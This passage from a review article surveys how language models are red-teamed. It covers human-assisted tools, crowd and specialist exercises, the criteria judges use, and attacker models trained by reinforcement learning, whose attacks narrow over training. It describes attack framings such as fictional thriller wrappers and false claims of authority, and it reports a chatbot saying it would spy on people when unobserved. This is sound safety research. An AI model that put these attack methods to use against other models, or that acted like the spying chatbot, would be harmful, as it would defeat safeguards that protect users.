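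Rastogi and colleagues report an average of 0.83 failures per minute, although their averages per person come to about 0.79. The language model wrote 80% of the failing tests for the classifier and 64% of those for the bot, and participants wrote the rest. In both tasks, about 37% of the failures came directly from the new request templates.

These percentages show who wrote the tests, but people still chose most of the topics. The six participants created 27 topics of their own and only two overlapped, so six people in half an hour had clearly not come close to covering all the topics worth testing.

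Participants used the "Not sure" label most when testing the bot, on about six tests per person, compared with fewer than two for the classifier. They didn't know, for example, whether the bot should say which of two phone brands is better. A developer would have to settle such questions before anyone could count the failures.

### How much the speed-ups prove

AdaTest++ users did not clearly find failures faster than AdaTest users. Rastogi and colleagues report that participants in earlier studies found 0.6 to 2 failures per minute with AdaTest and 0.2 to 0.5 with CheckList, which puts the AdaTest++ rate near the bottom of AdaTest's range. The AdaTest++ participants had a harder task, because most of the earlier participants were given a narrow topic and some starting tests. But nobody in the AdaTest++ study used AdaTest for comparison, so the extra control may have raised the rate, lowered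 it or made no difference.

The evidence that AdaTest beat CheckList is stronger. Ten people is a small sample, but the advantage was large and appeared on every topic. It is less clear how far the result extends. Eight minutes is long enough to find the easy failures in a topic, but too short to show what happens after that. The targets were classifiers and language models from 2022 or earlier, and most of the failures were wrong labels on ordinary sentences. Current models make fewer such mistakes and would write better suggestions than GPT-3 did, so we can't use the old rates to predict what a person would find today.

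Every comparison also had a person in both conditions. *AdaT²* (2026), a paper on a method for testing conversational agents, groups AdaTest with CheckList as approaches in which people write, filter or label the tests. Neither AdaTest team tried replacing the person with a program that kept the highest-scoring proposals. This gap is important because Ribeiro and Lundberg believed that most of the non-experts' gain came from the language model's exploration and from moving step by step toward failures. If they were right, an automated loop might have found many of the same failures. It would also have kept invalid tests, such as the sentence about being silenced, unless it had a good judge.

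### Later tools and what their users found

Hill climbing, like any directed search, finds little outside the topics a person has already chosen. To counter this, Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) built a tool called Weaver, described in *Beyond Testers' Biases*. The person enters a subject, and a language model lists related concepts by answering questions such as what types of it exist and what motivates it. Weaver then recommends ten concepts that are relevant but differ from one another, and the person picks which to test.

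Twenty graduate students tried Weaver and a rebuilt version of AdaTest for 30 minutes each, in balanced order. They tested how well ChatGPT recognized people's positions on feminism or climate change. With Weaver, the students identified 58% more concepts worth testing, and these fell into 48% more distinct clusters. Without it, they increasingly returned to clusters they had already covered. Some of this gain is unsurprising, since Weaver let students select concepts from a list, while the rebuilt AdaTest required them to think of their own.

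Students found about 11 failures in both conditions, or 0.44 per minute. Yang and colleagues expected Weaver's users to find more failures than the others in longer sessions, when the others would run out of ideas, but they did not test this. Weaver also biased which topics students explored. Its users rarely explored women in science and technology, a topic the unaided students often thought of.

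Other tools also encourage people to test beyond familiar areas. The tool in *Exploring Empty Spaces* (2024) suggests additions to parts of a test dataset that have few examples. *Vipera* (2025) applies the topic tree to image generators. It shows the contents of a batch of images as a tree, and a language model suggests more features to check and new prompts to try.

In *PersonaTeaming*, a person guides the tests by describing a character, or persona, and a model rewrites test prompts from that character's point of view. Eleven practitioners tried it. Those who edited the rewritten prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Time may explain both results, since writing personas left less time for improving prompts. Participants also held back more when they wrote as themselves than when they invented someone. All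 of them had tested by hand before using the tool, so the study can't separate the tool's effect from that of practice.

In the largest of these studies, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 university students, most of whom had never done any red teaming, to find failures in a shopping assistant built on Gemini 2.5. The students chose a product and a type of failure. In one condition they did everything else by hand. In the other, a model suggested three messages to send, flagged possible failures in the replies and drafted a report. The students spent 12 minutes in each condition, and about half started with each.

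The average success rate per student rose from 4.0% of messages without help to 14.2% with it. In total, the students counted 11 successes without help and 51 with it, close to the fivefold gain that experts had with AdaTest. But if every student used the full 12 minutes, they had one success per 77 minutes without help and one per 17 minutes with it, far fewer than the roughly one per minute that AdaTest users found. Park's students also had to write reports, and the studies differ in too many other ways to say how much of the gap is due to stronger targets. Of the 71 students, 35 had no success in either condition.

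With suggestions, the average student tried 3.3 kinds of attack, up from 2.5 without them. The group's overall coverage did not grow, because the unaided students had collectively tried every kind of attack and every type of failure on the researchers' lists. The suggestions mainly led more students to try the rarer attacks. Twenty-four students said the suggestions gave them ideas they would not have had. Six said the suggestions had influenced or narrowed their own writing, and one of the six had begun to copy the suggestions' style.

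Each student decided whether their own attacks had succeeded, and in the assisted condition they saw the software's opinion first. The software flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, but the students counted only 51 successes, so they did not simply accept its verdicts. They did keep its category for 264 of the flagged exchanges and its severity rating for 222, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. They also rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical severity, compared with 14% when they worked alone. The assisted attacks may have been better, or the software may have made the students harsher judges. To separate the two explanations, Park and colleagues recommend having experts judge the results without knowing which condition each conversation came from.

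## Sending groups of people to a chosen domain

In the shopping-assistant study, each of the 71 students chose what to look for. A company that pays a large group to attack its model usually wants more control, because people who choose freely can leave whole areas untested. It can recruit specialists in one field. It can give testers written instructions, called a *brief*, based on a *threat model*, which describes who might cause harm, to whom and by what means. It also has to decide what counts as a failure, preferably before testing starts.

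### Where people go under an open brief

In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, crowdworkers mostly chose their own targets. Ganguli and colleagues told them to make the AI "behave badly," to be creative and to stick to one topic per conversation. The researchers wanted to compare four kinds of model at three sizes. Models that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they got bigger, while the other three kinds did not. The models are long out of date, but the attacks are still a useful record of what people try when nobody assigns them a target.

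Many workers tried to make the models produce offensive or violent text. Reviewers labeled a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic, and the most common labels were discrimination, hate speech, violence, nonviolent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for malicious programs, although the models had been trained partly on Python code. Anthropic staff had found that a model would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but this type of attack was also missing from the crowd's data.

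Mentioning code in the brief might have closed the first gap. Ganguli and colleagues left it out to encourage creativity, and admitted they did not know how to balance creativity with guidance.

The pay also affected what people wrote. Most workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, so they made more per hour by finishing faster. Some wrote one template, a request for an insulting term that starts with a given letter, and reused it with different letters and subjects. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) warned about the same problem.

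### A different assignment for every conversation

Google DeepMind gave its testers much less freedom. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model in January 2024. For each conversation, software filled in a template with random values to produce a new brief. It specified up to five things:

- a rule from the safety policy that the tester should get the model to break
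- how hard to push, on a scale of low, medium or high
- a use to imitate, such as looking up facts or seeking entertainment
- a topic, which testers picked themselves but had to commit to before starting
- for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both

One tester might have to pose as someone looking up facts and press the model hard to produce a stereotype about Asian women. Another might have to seek dangerous medical advice while barely pressing the model.

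To see which subjects the conversations covered, Weidinger and colleagues compared a sample from STAR with samples from three other sources: Anthropic's exercise, a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, and conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Software sorted all the conversations into 20 clusters by similarity, and reviewers named the clusters. The table shows the share of each sample that fell into each of seven clusters, rounded to the nearest percent.

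| Cluster | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 25% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Racism | 16% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 14% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 1% | 21% | 1% | 0% |
| Refusals and questions about AI training | 1% | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 1% | 0% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

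STAR's testers clearly followed their briefs, but it is less clear that they achieved broader coverage. STAR's three largest clusters held 56% of its sample, compared with 52% for Anthropic's three largest and 43% for DEF CON's. The paper claims better coverage in its abstract, but in its discussion it claims only that open-ended briefs did not produce broader coverage than STAR's and that STAR gave more control over the target. Even that comparison is rough, because the exercises used different models and different people, and nobody gave half of one group an open brief and the other half an assigned one.

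Random assignment also lets the team compare failure rates across combinations afterwards. The model was no more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped text about any one race or gender taken separately. But when Weidinger and colleagues looked at race and gender together, they found that it produced more stereotypes about some groups of women of color than about white men.

Each parameter added to the brief multiplies the number of conversations needed for such comparisons. If a pharmacy wanted 50 conversations for every pairing of ten drug types with six kinds of customer, it would need 10 × 6 × 50 = 3,000. Adding three levels of how hard the customer pushes would raise that to 9,000. Each added parameter also makes the brief harder to follow, which is why STAR stopped at five.

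### Matching the judge to the harm

Anthropic's attackers rated their own success, and three reviewers later rated a sample of 1,000 conversations. The four ratings of each conversation agreed poorly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced each rating to success or failure.

STAR deliberately assigned its judges as well as its attackers. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. When an attacker had tried to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about a group, members of that group usually judged the result. For comparison, outsiders also judged some of these conversations. Group members said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases and outsiders in 39%. (One sentence in the paper gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables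 give 38% or 39%.) The gap was clear for hate speech, at 50% against 41%, but too small to be reliable for stereotypes.

Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when a user said something offensive and the model failed to challenge it. There is no independent answer to check these judgments against, so a higher rate of objection is not necessarily more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have the best claim to decide whether it is offensive.

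Belonging to the targeted group made no clear difference to how often testers' attacks succeeded. Testers who targeted their own group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for other testers, a gap that chance could easily explain. An organizer with only a few people from an affected group might therefore do better to have them judge conversations than attack the model.

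Two judges rated each STAR conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings were two or more points apart, a third person, whom Weidinger and colleagues call an arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a separate rating with reasons. The team kept all three ratings. Arbitrators usually agreed with part of each judge's explanation. Overall agreement was still only 0.50, on a scale similar to Anthropic's.

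The written reasons showed where the rules were vague. Judges disagreed about whether a story that depicts discrimination "promotes" it, and about whether to blame the model when a tester had tricked it. An organizer who reads these reasons can settle such questions in the next brief, but couldn't do so from the average score alone.

### What specialists contribute

Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked models how to make bombs or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether those workers could tell a workable answer from a useless one. Wording can also sway non-specialists. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people's harm ratings for the same dangerous content differed by as much as 100 points when only the phrasing changed.

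OpenAI recruits outside specialists partly for this reason. Ahmad and colleagues explain that it picks people to suit the chosen domains. Ideally, each domain has a threat model framed as the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In medicine, for example, testers might ask whether a new model has become more overconfident or invents more citations.

The organizer also decides which version of the model people attack. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but its failures may disappear before release. Testing a finished product shows what customers will encounter, but they may find the problems first. OpenAI often lets specialists test whatever they like in exploratory work, but it specifies the domains, threat models and report format for more structured work.

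Specialists have tested OpenAI's models on biology protocols and laboratory safety, and have contributed knowledge of law and regional politics. Outside testers have also found problems that nobody had planned to test for. While testing GPT-4o's speech features, they found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, which Ahmad and colleagues give as an example of a novel risk. OpenAI then built safeguards and automated tests to detect when the model strays from its preset voice.

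A company can also choose the people and let them choose the domain. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, with no conditions on what the labs study. Microsoft is also recruiting specialists in particular languages, regions and types of attack to test systems directly, because its internal team cannot cover them all.

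### Deciding what counts as a violation

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and ran automated judges from them on identical outputs. The judges' results sometimes differed enough to change which model looked safer. Some judges counted any reply that was not a refusal as a successful attack, while others counted only replies that could plausibly cause harm.

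CSET (2024) reports that organizers of a 2024 contest at DEF CON defined a flaw in advance as any behavior that significantly departed from the model's published documentation. Contestants had to show that their input was statistically likely to cause the behavior, which ruled out lucky one-off results. Assessing the reports still required judgment, and a team of people worked through the weekend to review every one.

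The line between legitimate and harmful use is especially hard to draw in cybersecurity. A port scanner finds the open entry points on a network, which can help a security team close them or a criminal get in. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain how their company, Scale, handles this. Scale sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the work is needed.

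Scale's graders score the request before seeing the response, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look malicious. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to do. Working code for an attack brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user only has to point the code at a target and doesn't have to write it first.

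The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. If a model supplies a working scanner, the finding is medium when the user asked to check their own code and critical when the user named a target. Graders score whole conversations, since attackers can split a job into harmless-looking pieces. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 prompts. People had written the prompts to cover eight attacker capabilities, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. The worst performer, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%.

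For these figures, a language model judged each response and counted it as a violation if it was offensive in orientation and specific enough to act on. Judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 44% to 1%. But each prompt was a single message, so the rates do not show how a model would hold up against a persistent attacker. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, with cyber experts judging what they build.

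Defining harm in the testers' brief may make their attacks less successful. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, 15.1% of attacks succeeded when the brief defined the harm, compared with 18.7% when it did not. Attacks succeeded more often when the brief included worked examples (21.7%) than when it did not (14.4%). However, the attackers were language models, and a definition may have prompted them to refuse. The briefs also came from only five templates, which differed in many other ways. An organizer can avoid this possible drawback by giving the full definitions only to the judges.

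### Time, skill and harm to testers

STAR took 3,236 paid hours, or about 23 minutes per conversation, and half of that time was spent on judging. At the same pace, the pharmacy's 3,000 conversations would take about 1,160 hours. STAR paid people for their time, so they had no reason to rush, but paying this way makes each conversation more expensive. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that smaller organizations may not be able to afford testing by outside specialists at scale.

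The results also depend on who takes part. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were much better attackers than others, even after accounting for which models they attacked. Recruitment limits what an organizer can test, too. STAR had fewer conversations than planned about Asian men, Hispanic men and nonbinary people, because the team could not find enough members of those groups to judge the conversations. As models improve, testers will need more expertise just to recognize a dangerous answer.

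The work can harm the testers themselves. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that it can be harder than moderating content, because testers have to play the attacker and help create the material that disturbs them. They cite reports of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts among testers. Much of their argument relies on comparisons with other jobs, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that little research had studied the question directly.

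Anthropic's surveys were more encouraging, with workers reporting mostly positive feelings. But Anthropic had encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate, and a directed search removes some of that protection. To compensate, STAR built in rest and let people opt out of tasks. Being a target of the harm does not always make the work worse for the tester. Kim, Lim and Jo (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, worked with 20 South Koreans who face prejudice because they attended less prestigious colleges. Taking part gave them a greater sense of agency, but the researchers also stress the need to protect such testers' well-being.

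### Blind spots in the brief

Even a careful brief can lead every tester to miss problems that customers have. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations users flagged, but only about 1% of STAR's and Anthropic's. Another 13% of the flagged conversations concerned images or software. STAR had none of these, partly because its testers could not upload files. Users may flag an answer just because it is unhelpful, so these were not all safety failures. A pharmacy could still read its own customers' complaints before writing a brief, and reserve some of the testers' hours for problems the brief does not mention.

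## How attacker models search widely, and why they narrow

When people test a model by following a brief, they look for the problems its author thought of. An attacker model can write questions on hundreds of subjects that nobody listed, and each question costs so little that the search can be worthwhile even if most of them find nothing. But when developers train the attacker to succeed more often, it tends to repeat whatever worked and stop searching widely.

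### Four ways to generate questions

In the 2022 experiment, Perez and colleagues used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, as both the attacker model that wrote the questions and the chatbot that answered them. They trained a much smaller version of Gopher to judge the replies, using conversations in which people had marked the offensive replies. This classifier estimated the probability that a reply was offensive, and the team counted a probability of 0.5 or more as a failure.

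The simplest way to generate questions was *zero-shot sampling*, in which the attacker gets an instruction but no examples. The team gave it the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, and it continued the list. The model picks its words partly at random, so the team could repeat this until it had 500,000 different questions.

*Few-shot sampling* adds five of those questions to the prompt as examples. The team drew them at random but heavily favored the ones that had already worked:

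**chance of picking a question ∝ e^(r / 0.1)**

Here *r* is the judge's probability that the reply to the question was offensive. A question with *r* = 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one with *r* = 0.1.

For *supervised training*, the team trained the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, so that it would write more like them. They made only one pass through these questions, because more passes might have reduced the variety of the attacker's own.

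*Reinforcement learning* started from the attacker that supervised training had produced. The attacker writes a question, receives a reward that depends on the reply, and adjusts its weights so that questions with high rewards become more likely. Training aims to maximize

**(1 − α) × average reward − α × drift from the starting model**

The reward is −ln(1 − *r*), which is 0.7 when the judge assigns a 50% probability that the reply is offensive and 4.6 when it assigns 99%. A text without a question mark gets −3. The drift is a *KL divergence*, which measures how far the attacker's next-word probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Perez and colleagues penalized drift to keep the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward question. They tried three values of α, and a lower value lets the attacker drift further.

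### What the four methods found

The table compares questions from each method with questions that people wrote. Self-BLEU measures repeated wording. For each question, the team calculated how closely its word sequences matched those of 1,000 others from the same method and kept the highest match. A score near 100 means almost every question has a near-copy. The last column gives the share of three-word sequences that are distinct, so a higher number means more variety.

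| Method | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42 | 71% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44 | 67% |
| Supervised training | 8.7% | 50 | 62% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 52 | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79 | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84 | 23% |
| Questions written by people | 11.7% | 49 | 69% |

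Few-shot sampling doubled the success rate with almost no loss of variety. Reinforcement learning raised it much further, to 42.3% with the weakest penalty, but 78% of the questions in that setting contained the word "invisible." The chatbot often gave a bad answer when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, for example that it would spy on people. The high success rate therefore mostly reflects one weakness. Variety fell abruptly, with most of the loss between α = 0.4 and α = 0.35.

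A smaller attacker with 7 billion parameters did surprisingly well without any training. With few-shot sampling that favored past successes even more strongly, 13.4% of its questions drew offensive replies, and its Self-BLEU was only 34. However, 36% of its questions were offensive themselves, and such questions easily draw offensive replies.

The team also reused the 500,000 zero-shot questions to look for a different kind of failure, leaks of training data. A program checked the chatbot's replies for any run of 13 words that also appeared in its training data, and found 1,709 replies that contained one. In 821 of these, the copied passage occurred only once in the training data. Nobody had written the questions to cause leaks. An advantage of a broad search is that a new judge can find new failures in old transcripts.

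The offensiveness classifier matched people's labels on 84.5% of its test examples, so an unknown share of the 18,444 zero-shot failures are probably false alarms.

### How these failures differed from the ones people found

The human-written questions came from an earlier project that paid people to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. Perez and colleagues asked the Gopher chatbot 2,598 of the opening questions from that project. These questions were close to those of the attacker trained with α = 0.4 in both success and variety.

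This comparison is somewhat unfair to the human attackers, because they had been attacking other chatbots, while the trained attacker models had learned from the Gopher chatbot's replies.

The kinds of failure are more informative than the rates. About 36% of the people's questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2% of the zero-shot questions. Based on the published breakdown, about five-sixths of the zero-shot failures followed an inoffensive question, compared with about a quarter of the failures that people caused. The people's questions mostly showed how the chatbot responds to provocation, while the attacker model's questions showed that the chatbot could also be offensive to someone making small talk, a failure that a polite customer might run into by accident.

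The team also listed the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, and 37 of them never appeared in the human dataset. The difference in size weakens this evidence, because half a million questions will include many phrases that a much smaller dataset lacks. The team did not count how many of the people's discoveries the attacker model missed.

### Why training for success leads to repetition

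Mode collapse happens because training maximizes the attacker's average success rate. Suppose an attacker can write three kinds of question, which succeed 50%, 45% and 5% of the time. Its average is highest when it writes only the first kind. A developer would also want to know about the second kind, which is nearly as effective, but training gives no extra reward for finding a second weakness.

A penalty for drift softens this. If the starting model writes all three kinds equally often, the best mix under such a penalty is

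**share of a kind ∝ starting share × e^(success rate / β)**

where β is the strength of the penalty. The table gives the resulting mixes.

| What training aims for | First kind | Second kind | Third kind | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Success with a strong penalty (β = 0.1) | 62% | 37% | 1% | 48% |
| Success with a weak penalty (β = 0.02) | 92% | 8% | 0% | 50% |
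| Success alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Shares in proportion to success | 50% | 45% | 5% | 46% |

The weak penalty gains less than two percentage points of success over the strong one and loses most of the second kind. The formula also implies that any such penalty can preserve the starting model's variety but can't add to it. If the starting model never writes a kind of question, that kind's share starts at zero and stays there, whatever its success rate.

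The last row of the table comes from a different objective. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains an attacker to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, so an attack that works nearly as well as the best one appears nearly as often. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) tried this approach with a small attacker and a small target. After supervised training alone, 8% of the attacks succeeded and their average similarity was 0.62, on a scale where identical attacks score 1. After the proportional training and a final round of learning from the best attacks, 79% succeeded and the similarity fell to 0.54.

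So success and variety can rise together, at least when the attacker starts out weak. The study did not include the same attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much of the variety came from the new objective. Ozcam and colleagues still considered the attacks too similar.

### How much variety recent attackers lose

The attackers in several 2026 studies learn with a method called GRPO, in which a model writes a group of attacks on the same goal and each attack's score depends on how it did relative to the others:

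**score = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards**

Suppose 4 of 16 attacks succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If three of the four successes present the request as part of a novel, the update mainly makes that framing more likely. More attacks in the next group use it, so more of the successes do too. If all 16 attacks eventually succeed, every score is zero, and the scores do not push the attacker toward other kinds of attack.

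In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft trained an attacker with 14 billion parameters against GPT-4.1, using requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. Its success rate with a single message rose from 23% to 79%, but its attacks narrowed. By the end, it almost always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

They also trained a small target model to resist such an attacker. Its failure rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on a standard set of harmful requests, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of jailbreaks, prompts people use to get around a model's safeguards. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of attacks in training may explain the weaker result.

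Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of diversity over time in three training runs with a similar attacker. Tava also trained the target, updating it once for every two attacker updates. The attacker was rewarded only for success, and its instructions mentioned no strategies. After each update, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests held out of training.

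Tava used *embedding distance* to compare the attacks. A separate model computes one embedding for each whole attack, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The distance between two attacks is 1 minus the similarity of their embeddings. Tava divided the average distance between attacks on the same request by the average before training. A result of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were before training.

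After 24 updates, the three results were 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, so the attackers had lost 37% to 39% of their variety. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. In two of the runs, variety rose at first, in one case to 1.66 times its initial value. A team that checked only the first few updates of those runs could have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

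Part of the decline came from the attacks getting longer, because long texts tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the three results rose to about 0.7, so length explains roughly a fifth of the measured decline. Tava also stopped training after seeing that variety had fallen clearly below a preset threshold, so the published margins of error are probably too narrow.

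### Where the narrowing starts

Attackers may narrow their search because the target learns to block most attacks, leaving only a few that work. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this explanation by comparing a target that received training with one that stayed fixed. If the explanation were right, the attacker should have kept using varied attacks against the fixed target. A third version trained the target but halved the size of the attacker's learning steps.

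| Version | Variety kept after 12 updates | Variety kept after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Target also trained | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Fixed target | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Target also trained, attacker's steps halved | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The attacker narrowed sooner against the fixed target, so training the target delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. The smaller steps also delayed it, but they slowed learning. After 12 updates, only 16% of attacks succeeded in the version with smaller steps, compared with 50% and 61% in the other two.

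Tava also re-examined the three earlier runs and found that the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attempts at each of the 72 updates, including the first. The attacker was therefore always learning from a narrower set of attacks than it had written. In the new runs, attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other attacks. These results suggest that the narrowing starts with the reward, but they don't prove it, because Tava did not try a different reward and ran each version only once. Two of the versions had identical settings for their first two updates, and they had still diverged by 0.16 at that point.

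Near the end of training, at least 80% of the attacks in the versions with full-size steps began with the same four words. Yet a measure of shared three-word sequences barely changed throughout, because the rest of each attack used different words, so a team that tracked only that measure would have missed the decline.

Counting strategies can also fail to detect narrowing. In one of the earlier runs, successful attacks spread more evenly across seven broad strategies as training went on, but attacks within the same strategy became more alike.

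### Rewarding the attacker for variety

Bullwinkel and colleagues first tried making the attacker's word choice more random. They trained three attackers that differed only in this respect. One had no correction, one received a bonus for randomness in its opening words, and one used a method that rebalances each update to keep randomness steady. The embedding distances are again measured between attacks on the same request.

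| Correction | Success rate | Self-BLEU (0 to 1) | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Bonus for randomness | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Rebalanced updates | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The bonus improved both measures of variety but lowered the success rate by ten points. The researchers read the attacks and found that the attacker had replaced the thriller with a documentary, a screenplay or a training course, but still placed the harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting. A slightly larger bonus made the attacker's text incoherent. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that a reward for variety has to apply to strategies, not individual words.

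A more direct remedy is to reward novelty. In 2024 Hong and colleagues proposed *curiosity-driven red teaming*, which gives an attack a higher reward if it differs from the attacker's earlier ones. In the example with three kinds of question, suppose that a kind the attacker has not used recently earns a bonus of 0.1. After a run of the first kind, the second is worth 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, more than the first kind's 0.5, so the attacker switches. Once the attacker has used the second kind for a while, the first is worth more again. But if the bonus were 0.5, the third kind would be worth 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, and the attacker would spend much of its time on new questions that hardly ever work.

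*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reports mixed results with a diversity reward. The researchers first collected attacks that their attacker model wrote before training. During training, they rewarded it more for attacks whose embeddings were less similar to those in this collection.

In one setting, the diversity reward slightly lowered the attacker's success on the goals used in training but raised it on new goals. The successful attacks were also more varied than those of the untrained attacker. When the team then added the same reward to the setting that had worked best without it, training collapsed and the attacker ended with very low success rates. Each result comes from a single run. A smaller diversity reward might have worked, but the team lacked the resources to try other weightings.

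The diversity reward also has a design weakness, because it measures each attack's distance from a fixed collection and not from the attacker's other new attacks. An attacker could therefore score well by repeating one unusual attack. That did not happen in the successful setting, but when the researchers read samples, they could not identify anything new about the attacks that the reward had produced.

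Their attackers lost only a little variety without the diversity reward, and the more successful attackers were also more varied. Each training prompt included a specific example of the goal and a suggested disguise, while Tava left strategies out of the prompt. The two studies differ in many other ways, but varied prompts may have prevented much of the narrowing.

More recent methods try to reward new strategies instead of new wording. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), attackers can satisfy ordinary diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies, and the attackers' estimated coverage of unseen attacks stops growing during training. The paper's method rewards an attack for using a strategy that is not on a list, which the method updates during the search.

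*CoFiBreak* (2026) identifies a related problem with embedding distance. Two attacks that use the same trick can be far apart because their subjects differ. A request for a wrong dose and a request for someone's prescription look very different even if both pretend to come from a nurse. Comparing only attacks on the same request, as Tava did, avoids most of this problem. *CoFiBreak* instead rewards the attacker for varied content and for covering more strategies on a fixed list. Its attacker found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful strategies as the best alternative in tests on leading models.

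### Generating varied goals first

In 2024 Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI separated choosing a goal from writing the attack. Their method first generates a large and varied set of goals automatically, then trains an attacker that is given one goal at a time and rewarded for achieving it. If the goal is to get a wrong dose out of the pharmacy's chatbot, the attacker earns no reward for making it leak a prescription, so it can't rely on the same kind of failure for every goal.

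An attacker model that is given varied goals will produce attacks on varied subjects, but it can still reuse the same method. The subjects can also only be as varied as the list of goals. The attackers that Bullwinkel and Tava trained received many different harmful requests and learned to handle most of them in similar ways. OpenAI's method also rewards an attack for differing from the attacker's earlier attempts, presumably because varied goals don't guarantee varied strategies.

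### Keeping the best attack in every cell of a grid

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, keeps its attacks varied by storing them in a grid. One axis might list subjects and the other attack styles, and each cell holds the best attack found so far for that combination. As Ozcam and colleagues describe it, the method picks an existing attack and has language models modify it repeatedly. It compares each new attack only with the one already in its cell.

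Suppose the pharmacy sets up a grid with two subjects and three styles. The judge scores each attack from 0 to 1. With invented scores, a search might go as follows:

1. The first attack seeks a wrong dose for a child by claiming to come from a nurse. It scores 0.6 and goes into the grid.
2. A model rewrites it as an invented story. This version scores only 0.3, but its cell is empty, so it stays.
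3. The model rewrites the first attack to seek a customer's prescription records. It scores 0.2 and stays for the same reason.
4. A new attack about doses that also claims authority scores 0.5. The cell already holds a 0.6, so the search discards the new one.
5. The model turns the weak attack on prescription records into an invented story. It scores 0.7 and fills another empty cell.
6. The model adapts that story to children's doses. It scores 0.8 and replaces the 0.3.

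| | Claimed authority | Invented story | Repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's doses | 0.6 | 0.8 | empty |
| Prescription records | 0.2 | 0.7 | empty |

The best attack came from a series of rewrites, including an earlier version that scored 0.2. An attacker trained only for success would have learned to avoid attacks like that earlier version, but the grid kept the low-scoring one because it was the best of its kind so far.

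The pharmacy can now calculate its coverage, counting an attack as successful if it scores above 0.5:

**coverage = cells with a best score above 0.5 / all cells = 3 / 6 = 50%**

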